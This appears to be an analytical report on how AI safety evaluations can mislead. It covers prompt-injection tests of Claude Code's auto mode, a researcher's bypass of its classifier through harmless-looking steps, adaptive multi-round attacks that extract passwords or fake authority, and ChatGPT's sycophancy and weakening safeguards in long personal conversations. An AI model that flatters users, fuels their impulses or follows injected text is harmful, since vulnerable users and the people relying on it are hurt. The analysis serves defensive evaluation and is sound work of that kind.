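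A team that catches fewer cases also spends less, so its choice isn't necessarily a mistake. But the models were told that a missed case was fatal, and the same models were more cautious when working alone. The transcripts suggest that this is because each programmer tended to stay within its own part of the job, and teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and fix it. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the average gap between single agents and teams on the sepsis task fell from 24 points to 4. The evidence was weaker for the recommender.

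This analysis can't prove that the lack of checking caused the gap. A language model labelled the behaviours with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to support them with quotations.

The experiments with different team structures are stronger evidence. Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back up to a single agent's score. On the recommender, it worked for most models, but teams of Opus 4.6 still scored 8 points below a single agent.

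## No successful attacks until the attacker adapts

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team customers. In this mode an AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with a test in which none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded. Less than three weeks later, a security researcher reported an attack that worked in most of his runs.

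### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Auto mode has two layers, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The first scans the web pages, files and other material the agent reads, and warns the agent about anything that looks like an attempt to hijack it. The second checks risky kinds of action, such as shell commands, before they run. The second layer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the material the agent has read, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly.

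In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic had hired, ran 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each, without showing them to Anthropic beforehand. Outside the test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 each resisted all 720 attempts in auto mode.

The attacks were good enough to work against another strong model. They succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol running in OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

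The test gives little evidence about auto mode itself, however, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without it. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts.

A test of browser agents is better evidence. Anthropic's safety document for Opus 5 reports ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5 and 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took this as a sign that the biggest security flaw in AI agents might be gone.

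Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't in the comparison, so the models in the test faced a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 document that such sets "can provide a false sense of security".

### How much a zero can rule out

The usual way to express how much a result of zero rules out is a 95% upper limit, the highest true rate at which that result would still occur 5% of the time. For 720 independent attempts, the limit p satisfies

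(1 − p)^720 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/720) = 0.42%.

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives almost the same answer.

But ten runs of one scenario aren't necessarily independent, because they all use the same attack on the same task. If an attack either always works or never does, nine of the ten runs add no information. The test then has 72 observations instead of 720, and the limit on the share of scenarios in which the attack works becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/72), or 4.1%. The truth is probably between these two cases, since repeated runs usually agree more often than chance would predict but don't always agree.

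Neither limit covers kinds of attack that the test didn't sample. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of attack, and only one of them works, in 70% of attempts. A test of 72 kinds chosen at random would have a 92.8% chance of missing the one that works, so it would usually produce no successful attacks. That result would be close to the average success rate across all 1,000 kinds, which is 0.07%, but an attacker who had found the right kind would still succeed 70% of the time. Forecasting rare failures from small samples therefore requires an assumption about which attacks people will use.

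A model that resists every attack in one setting can still be vulnerable in another. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, resisted all 200 attempts in a test of programming tasks. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface and reasoned before acting, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

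### An attack outside the sample

The day after Anthropic's announcement, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) asked in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* for independent confirmation that no attacks had succeeded. He doubted that any version of auto mode could protect against a malicious software package that a project appeared to need.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tested the result against a targeted attack. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, published under the name wunderwuzzi (2026), he reported that he could get Claude to run an attacker's code when a user had asked only for a summary of a website. He did this by making each step look reasonable. He ran three variants of the attack five times each, and each variant worked three or four times, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

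Five runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Three successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%, and four out of five give one from 28% to over 99%. Together, the variants worked in 10 or 11 of 15 runs, which still gives a wide range, from about 38% to 92%. But even the lowest of these figures is far above the limits from Anthropic's test, so chance in one of the two samples can't explain the difference.

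Both results can be true because the tests measured different things. Trajectory Labs measured how often a set of attacks developed on an older model worked on newer ones. Rehberger measured how often one attack worked after he had developed it for this product. His figures don't show how many ideas he tried before finding one that worked, or how long a less experienced attacker would need. He called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

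The attack was also not, strictly speaking, a prompt injection. Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) credits a reader with pointing out that Claude never followed a malicious instruction from the website. The danger was in the files around it. The attack therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about prompt injection, but a user can't rely on that claim to decide whether it is safe to let the agent read unfamiliar websites. In a few runs, the safeguard made things worse. Claude noticed the intrusion and tried to stop the attacker's program, but auto mode blocked the command.

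Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. In his paraphrase, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and no guarantee of security. Crosley writes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Anthropic doesn't expect a classifier to catch a determined attack made up of harmless-looking steps, and that it regards isolation from the rest of the computer and control of network access as the real protection. The Next Web presents this last point as Rehberger's own reading. Anthropic had also said in the announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems.

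### Auto mode against human reviewers

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that the alternative is worse. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 the testers stopped. In 110 cases, neither stopped the command.

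People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's performance didn't change. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than a developer with real data at stake. But the gap is large, and Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission requests, though most of those are probably harmless.

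Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. That figure is an average over commands chosen to look dangerous, whereas an attacker would choose one that looks routine. The agent's ordinary mistakes can also be hard to recognise. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that an earlier version of auto mode had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, compared with 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

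Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, helped Anthropic improve auto mode's classifier by inserting artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions and sharing some of the successful ones. After Anthropic had strengthened auto mode, Apollo tested it again and included attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. The strengthened version caught about half of the unseen attacks that had previously got through, which is evidence that it improved against similar attacks and not only against the examples Apollo had shared. However, the next attacker can study the strengthened version and adapt to it.

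### Success over fifteen rounds

Anthropic's test and Rehberger's differed in the attack, the number of runs and the people involved. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured the effect of adaptation under more controlled conditions, using language models to attack other language models in 21 scenarios. In each scenario the defender has a job, such as reviewing research papers or answering support tickets, and the attacker writes part of the material the defender processes. The attacker wins if the defender produces a specific forbidden result, such as an approval it should have withheld or a password it should have kept secret.

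After each failed attempt, the attacker sees the defender's reply and can revise its text. It has up to 15 rounds, and the defender starts each one with no memory of the others. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles. With five contests for every combination of scenario, attacker and defender, that made 945 contests. The table gives the share of contests that the attacker had won by a given round:

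| Defender | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 5.1% | 7.3% | 13.0% | 16.8% |

A test that ended after one round would have found no weakness in two of the models. The rates were still rising when the contests ended, so the figures for round 15 aren't upper limits. All three successful attacks in the first round were against Gemini, which also did worst by the end, so the first round hinted at the ranking. But three successes are too few to rely on, and the difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 at round 15 could easily be due to chance.

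The researchers had adjusted the scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds. Some increase was therefore part of the design, and its size is weak evidence about ordinary tasks. The defenders also had no tools, so the study measured forbidden text and decisions rather than real transfers or deleted files.

### Learning from failed attempts

As in the Cisco study, extra tries alone could explain much of the increase over 15 rounds. Attacks succeeded in the first round in 3 of 945 contests, or 0.32%. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once in 4.7% of contests, well below the actual 11.4%. But with only three successes, the true first-round rate could be as high as 0.9%, which would give about 13%.

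Jain and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which every attacker had the same 15 attempts. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36. The difference is much too large to be chance, so the attackers did learn from their failures in these scenarios. With this information, Opus won 11 of 18 contests and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18, so the ability to learn also depended on the attacking model. The test used only three scenarios, which the researchers had selected.

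Memory helped defenders as well. With Opus as the attacker, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests (31 of 54) when the defender started afresh each time and 31.5% (17 of 54) when it could see the earlier rounds. This fits Owiredu-Ashley's finding that models tended to refuse more firmly later in an attack. Most of the improvement came from the scenario in which the defender extracts tasks from meeting notes, where successful attacks fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. They fell from 13 to 11 in a scenario about protecting a password and stayed at 5 in the third scenario.

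A defender can use its memory of earlier attempts only if the attacker has to stay in the same conversation. An attacker who can open a new chat, or plant text on a website for the next visitor's agent to read, faces a defender that has no record of those attempts.

In the same experiment, the result depended heavily on the attacker's instructions. Against a defender with no memory of the conversation, 31 of 54 attacks succeeded when the instructions were written for that defender, but only 2 succeeded when they were written for a defender with memory. The second set of instructions did worse even against the defender it was written for, with 8 of 54 attacks succeeding compared with 17 for the first set. A developer who tested only with the second set would have reported that the model was much safer.

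### Opposite weaknesses behind the averages

Jain and colleagues repeated two of the scenarios with 60 new contests per defender. In one, the defender has to protect a password left over from an earlier user's session. In the other, it decides whether to accept a research paper, and the attacker pretends to have the authority to change the reviewers' scores. These are the attack success rates:

| Defender | All 21 scenarios | Protecting the password | Resisting false authority |
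|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.9% | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.8% | 5.0% | 43.3% |

Opus and GPT-5.4 have similar averages, but attackers got the password from Opus five times as often. Gemini has the worst average but protected the password best. Picking the model with the lowest average rate could therefore be the wrong choice for a company whose assistant handles secrets from several users.

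The researchers chose these scenarios because the first results had differed so much, and extreme results often shrink when someone repeats the experiment. But the new contests showed the same pattern, and so did another set with Opus as the only attacker. In that set, the password rates were 63% for Opus, 23% for GPT-5.4 and 20% for Gemini, and the false-authority rates were 0%, 2% and 78%, in the same order.

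A test may also miss a weakness that a different attacker would find. GPT-5.4 won none of its 20 contests against Gemini in the false-authority scenario, while Opus won 11 and Gemini, attacking another copy of itself, won 15. Across all 21 scenarios, 16.8% of Opus's attacks succeeded, compared with 12.1% of Gemini's and 5.4% of GPT-5.4's. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, but this took three times as many contests.

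The results also depended on the definition of success. A broader check, which also counted forbidden information in quotations and refusals, raised the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152. Under this check, attacks succeeded 15.2% of the time against Opus and 10.8% against GPT-5.4, which reverses the two models' order. Some of the additional cases only repeated information that the attacker had supplied, so the broader count isn't necessarily better.

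### Attacks that work only on their first target

Jain and colleagues also reused the texts from 62 successful contests without changes. The attacks succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% against the other two models.

This is a reason for caution about any fixed attack set, including Trajectory Labs' set. Attacks developed for one model work much less well on another, so a low success rate may mean that the new model is safer or only that it is different. The size of the drop varies. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 come from the same developer and may share more weaknesses than models from rival companies, which would make Anthropic's test harder than these figures suggest.

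Anthropic's tests with an adaptive attacker have a milder form of the same limitation. For programming tasks, Anthropic used Shade, an attack tool from the security company Gray Swan that learns from its failures. Shade practised against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, and then attacked the new models.

### Twelve defences that had looked strong

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences ranged from giving the model extra instructions to retraining it on known attacks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, which usually used a fixed set of attacks or a general-purpose attack program that took no account of the defence.

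Nasr and colleagues chose whichever method seemed most likely to defeat each defence. Some of their programs repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attack. They also ran an online competition with more than 500 human participants. Attack success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences. For two defences that rely on extra instructions, the rate rose from as low as 1% with a standard set of attacks to more than 95%. Participants in the competition succeeded in every scenario, although the fixed attacks failed in all of them.

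The researchers checked every successful attack by hand, so mistakes by an automatic grader don't explain the results. They followed each inventor's own test, and the tests differed, so they don't compare the 12 defences with one another. Their results also don't show that every defence is useless. They tested each defence separately, on models that are now old, while auto mode combines several layers with a model that is itself hard to fool.

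Extra instructions can still help against an attacker with limited time. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the main document. Across six scenarios, this cut successful attacks from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270, even though the attacker could adapt for up to 15 rounds. Successes fell from 23 of 90 to none in the two scenarios involving false authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the password scenario. The study doesn't show how long the improvement would last against an effort like that of Nasr and colleagues.

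### Success as a function of attempts

A success rate is easier to interpret if it comes with the number of attempts. If the chance of success per attempt in scenario i is pᵢ, and attempts within a scenario are independent, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = average over scenarios of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k.

With k = 1, this is the ordinary success rate. As k grows, it approaches the share of scenarios in which the attack can work at all. As with the steady and erratic agents, the result over many attempts depends on whether failures are concentrated in a few scenarios or spread across many.

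The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a Gray Swan test that show the difference. The second row is what would happen if every attempt had the same chance:

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% |
| Same chance on every attempt | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% |

The single-attempt rate predicts attack success over ten attempts reasonably well but greatly overestimates it over 100. Some scenarios evidently resisted almost every attack, while others failed quickly.

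In the test with Shade, only 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded when the model reasoned before acting. But the attacker had 200 attempts in each of the 40 scenarios, and it succeeded at least once in 13 of them. Against the earlier Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 23 scenarios. The success rate per attempt was about 13 times lower for Opus 5, but the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell by less than half.

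Successful attacks were even more concentrated in the tests on computers with a graphical interface. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, and all the successes came from a single scenario out of 14. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. Based on the average rate, an attacker would need about 128 attempts for an even chance of success, but nine would be enough in the vulnerable scenario.

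Counting attempts can also reveal progress. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark with a fixed attack set, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards, but the other companies' models may have had some, which would bias the comparison against Anthropic's models.

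### How much effort a test should assume

Many developers would object that no real attacker has unlimited time, and that a test which assumes one will make every product look unsafe. Anthropic makes a similar point about its own adaptive tests, which it calls deliberately permissive. The attacker in those tests can practise on the exact scenarios and attack each one many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

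Nasr and colleagues reply that security researchers normally assume a strong attacker who knows how the system works. A defence tested against a weaker attacker might look stronger than it is. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computing power, as with encryption, but they wouldn't call it secure if someone could break it by renting ordinary hardware for a day.

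Real attackers also have ways around the limits that Anthropic describes. Anyone can subscribe to Claude Code and practise on their own copy, where the intended victim can't see the failed attempts. The repeated trials by Jain and colleagues suggest that a finished attack will often work again on the same model and task. An attacker can also reach many agents at once by putting the attack on a public web page. If 10,000 agents running Opus 5 read the page and nothing else stopped the attack, it would succeed about 20 times at the model's single-attempt rate of 0.2% on the newer Gray Swan benchmark.

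Whether an attack is worthwhile depends on its cost and what the attacker can gain. Suppose each attempt costs 10 cents and failed attempts have no other consequences. At the success rates in the programming test, one success would cost an average of $1.42 against Opus 4.8 and $17.86 against Opus 5. That increase might protect a shop's discount codes, but not bank details worth $1,000 to a thief. To make that theft unprofitable, the success rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

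The contests run by Jain and colleagues give a rough idea of how much effort a successful attack takes. They ran for about 104 hours in total and produced 108 successful attacks, or about one an hour, with no human involvement after the start. An ordinary criminal could manage that much effort, although the scenarios were simpler than a real product and the defending models were older. The attackers were also at a disadvantage because they were language models, which sometimes refuse to write attacks that a person would try.

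Rehberger and Willison both advise running coding agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access and keeping passwords and other credentials out of their reach. These precautions don't depend on an estimate of how hard an attacker will try. If the agent has no access to a company's customer records, an attacker who takes over the agent can't use it to steal them, whether the attack succeeds on the first attempt or the thousandth.

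## Safeguards in long personal conversations

Security tests are designed for cases where someone wants the model to fail. People who talk to ChatGPT about grief, loneliness or a frightening symptom usually aren't trying to make it fail, yet OpenAI has acknowledged failures in such conversations that its tests didn't detect.

### An update that users liked

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at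 the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Before its release, the update generally looked good in OpenAI's offline tests, which use prepared inputs and cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health.

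Some of the experts who talk to each model before launch said that this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers instead and later called that the wrong decision.

A larger A/B test might not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the replies, and someone who is told that their suspicions about a friend are justified may well click thumbs-up. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, so the test partly measured what the training had encouraged. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. That assessment was early, and the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, so the ratings may not have been the main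 cause.

OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time (*Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025, reposted on its forum). A rating of one reply can't measure how weeks of agreement affect a user.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the numbers look good. That is sensible after this failure, but the company hasn't said how often testers also feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless, so nobody can tell how many good updates the new rule would delay.

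### Long exchanges and the lawsuits

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might direct a user to a crisis line when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its own rules. The admission carries weight because OpenAI can study far more conversations than outsiders can, but OpenAI did not say how often the safeguards fail or after how many messages.

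Many tests couldn't have detected this problem. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers who studied chatbots' answers to questions about suicide acknowledged that they hadn't tried any multi-turn conversations.

On the day of OpenAI's statement, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died that spring sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT isolated their son from his loved ones. The suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, according to Fortune's account of the case (2025).

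In a court filing quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI denies responsibility and attributes any harm at least partly to misuse of the product. It also says that ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). That count and the count of flagged messages could both be correct, because a hundred appropriate replies don't rule out a dangerous one, and a flag on a user's message doesn't show how the model answered it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted the chats selectively.

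A California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026 (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The court found that the cases raise common questions, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law Project, an organisation that represents plaintiffs. The decision was procedural and did not determine whether GPT-4o was defective. In October, eight US states filed separate suits alleging that OpenAI had made unfounded claims of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI pointed in response to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). The families were still pursuing their cases in San Francisco in December 2026 (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over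 Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*).

Even if the plaintiffs prove every allegation, the suits can't establish how often safeguards fail, because people sue when something has gone badly wrong.

### From 27% to 92%

In October 2025 OpenAI published the results of an update to GPT-5, which had become ChatGPT's default model in August. More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing model answers, rating replies or giving advice. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025):

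| | Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August version: acceptable replies on hard cases, graded automatically | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| October version: the same test | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Estimated fall in undesired replies in actual use since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |

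The August version had looked much safer on other tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it scored between 92.6% and 96.7% on four tests that add known jailbreaks to harmful requests. In August, OpenAI also said that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The tests for mental health and emotional reliance didn't exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI ran them later.

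The scores are low partly because OpenAI again tested on conversations that its existing models had handled badly. A new model with different weaknesses would probably do better on those conversations even if it were no safer overall, just as attacks developed against one model often fail against another.

The size of the improvement also depends on the comparison. If the August version gave 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o and the October version gave 39% fewer, the October version gave about 19% fewer than the August one (0.61/0.75 = 0.81). The automatic test implies that unacceptable replies fell by about 89%, from 73% to 8%. These figures don't contradict each other, because the conversations and graders differed, but the largest one isn't a reliable estimate of the improvement that users experienced.

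Clinicians agreed with each other on what counts as a good reply 71% to 77% of the time. If all disagreements came from independent mistakes, and mistakes were equally likely on good and bad replies, each clinician would be wrong 13% to 18% of the time. That is more than the 8% of replies that failed the automatic mental health test. Many disagreements are probably reasonable differences of judgment, but in that case the 92% pass rate depends on whose judgment the automatic grader follows.

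OpenAI assembled a separate test set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability" on this set. This is evidence that reliability doesn't inevitably decline as conversations get longer, but the announcement doesn't define reliability, so the figure could be a share of replies or of whole conversations.

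### Tests with simulated users

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported further gains seven months later. An ordinary question can become dangerous because of something the user said much earlier, perhaps in another chat. OpenAI therefore trained a model to write safety summaries, which are short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult for a limited time when there is a serious risk. It also trained ChatGPT to use such context more carefully.

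In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, but the rate for suicide and self-harm can't have been above 66.7%, or a 50% increase would have taken it past 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the rate can't have started above 50%. Either way, the model failed to give the intended response in at least a third of these tests before the update. A score above 95% on the long conversations of October 2025 evidently didn't guarantee a similar score on a different hard set, though the model may also have changed.

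By July 2026 OpenAI was also using simulated users who respond to what the model says. In its safety document for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages in these conversations that complied with its policies. Its standard self-harm test grades only the final reply in a fixed dialogue:

| | Self-harm, standard test | Self-harm, simulated users | Mental health, simulated users | Emotional reliance, simulated users |
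|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 90.4% | 75.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.7% | 86.8% | 82.0% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.5% | 85.6% | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 96.2% | 94.7% | 98.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 95.4% | 90.5% | 98.9% | 95.7% |

The standard self-harm scores predicted the models' ranking with simulated users fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across the seven models, but they predicted the size of the drop less well. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 lost a point or less, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost almost nine. Sol also had the best mental health score and the worst self-harm score with simulated users, so averaging the three subjects would hide its main weakness.

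These are percentages of messages, so the share of conversations with at least one violation could be much higher. The simulated users were adversarial and OpenAI chose difficult cases, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the drop.

OpenAI added tests of its standards for teenagers in an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, according to the accompanying document. In its September safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said the model was safer than Sol, including in severe cases where the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

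### Why a long conversation might weaken a safeguard

"Safety training may degrade" describes what happens but not why. One possible cause is that the conversation outweighs the instructions that came before it. Standing instructions of 500 words make up half of a model's input after 500 words of chat, but only about 1% after 50,000. A smaller share doesn't necessarily mean less influence, since models learn to give some instructions priority.

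The user's replies may also reinforce agreement. When a user welcomes agreeable answers and argues with cautious ones, the text increasingly resembles a conversation in which agreement is expected. The model's adopted character may drift too. After the model has replied many times as a devoted companion, a warning may no longer fit the pattern it is continuing.

There is also a possible cause that involves no weakening at all. The model may treat a late question as harmless because it fails to connect it with earlier signs of distress. In that case the earlier conversation has too little influence, not too much. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same worrying message after different conversations:

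| Conversation before the message | Cause suggested by extra failures |
|---|---|
| Long, about unrelated subjects | Length itself |
| Short, with a user who rewards agreement | Reinforced agreement |
| Short, with earlier replies written as a devoted companion | Drift in character |
| Long, with warning signs near the beginning | Failure to connect earlier signs |

The best evidence that conversation length itself weakens safeguards comes from the agent experiment in which unrelated chores between the turns made Claude more likely to complete a harmful task. But a person in distress is very different from the user in that experiment, so the result may not apply to long personal conversations.

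The GPT-4o update is evidence that training can make a model more agreeable, though it doesn't show whether agreement grows during a conversation. OpenAI saw some cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory broadly increases it. The success of safety summaries fits the idea that models miss earlier warning signs. But OpenAI changed the training at the same time, so the summaries may not account for all of the improvement.

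There is less evidence for drift in character. The automated attacker that ended up thanking its target for its insights seems to be an example. Drift might also explain part of the rise in failures over the scripted conversations in *SafeMT*. The unusually cooperative replies in the history may have encouraged the model to stay cooperative, but the scripts also disguised the requests, which could also have contributed to the rise.

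Not all models get worse as a conversation continues. Models targeted by the automated attacker tended to refuse more firmly in later rounds. In the test of conversations with Chinese adolescents, some models gave fewer risky answers in four-turn conversations than in response to single messages. Neither study compared the same requests in conversations of different lengths.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured sycophancy, escalation and the reinforcement of delusions over the course of conversations, and found that conversations with nearly the same average scores could develop very differently. For example, a model's agreement with a delusion might steadily rise from 1 to 5 on a ten-point scale in one conversation and fall from 5 to 1 in another. Both average 3, but only the first is consistent with safeguards weakening over time.

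The audit also found large differences between ChatGPT's chat interface and the programming interface that researchers usually use for automated tests. Even a careful long-conversation test run through the programming interface can therefore give misleading results about the chat product. In the chat interface, GPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o did, which suggests that developers' choices matter as well as conversation length. Even the updated models showed substantial levels of the harmful behaviours.

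### A small share of 900 million people

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026 more than 900 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the October rates still applied, they would amount to about 1.35 million and 630,000 people a week, with some people in both groups. These are estimates of how many users may be in distress, and they don't show how many received a bad reply or whether ChatGPT caused the distress.

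OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such estimates a lot. If 1,500 of a million users are at risk, a detector that finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. The estimated share at risk would then be 0.23% instead of 0.15%.

Small user trials are also a poor safeguard because few users show signs of a mental health crisis in any given week. At OpenAI's estimated rates, an A/B test with 10,000 users would include about 15 people a week with explicit signs of suicidal intent and seven with possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if the new model responded badly to all of them, they would barely affect the average rating.

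Tests of hard cases avoid that problem, but their failure rates can't be applied to the whole user base. The October version failed 9% of the suicide and self-harm test, but OpenAI had picked the test conversations for their difficulty. Multiplying 1.35 million people by 9%, which gives about 120,000 bad replies a week, is therefore meaningless. The failure rate in actual use can't be worked out from the 65% fall in undesired replies either, because OpenAI didn't publish the rate it fell from.

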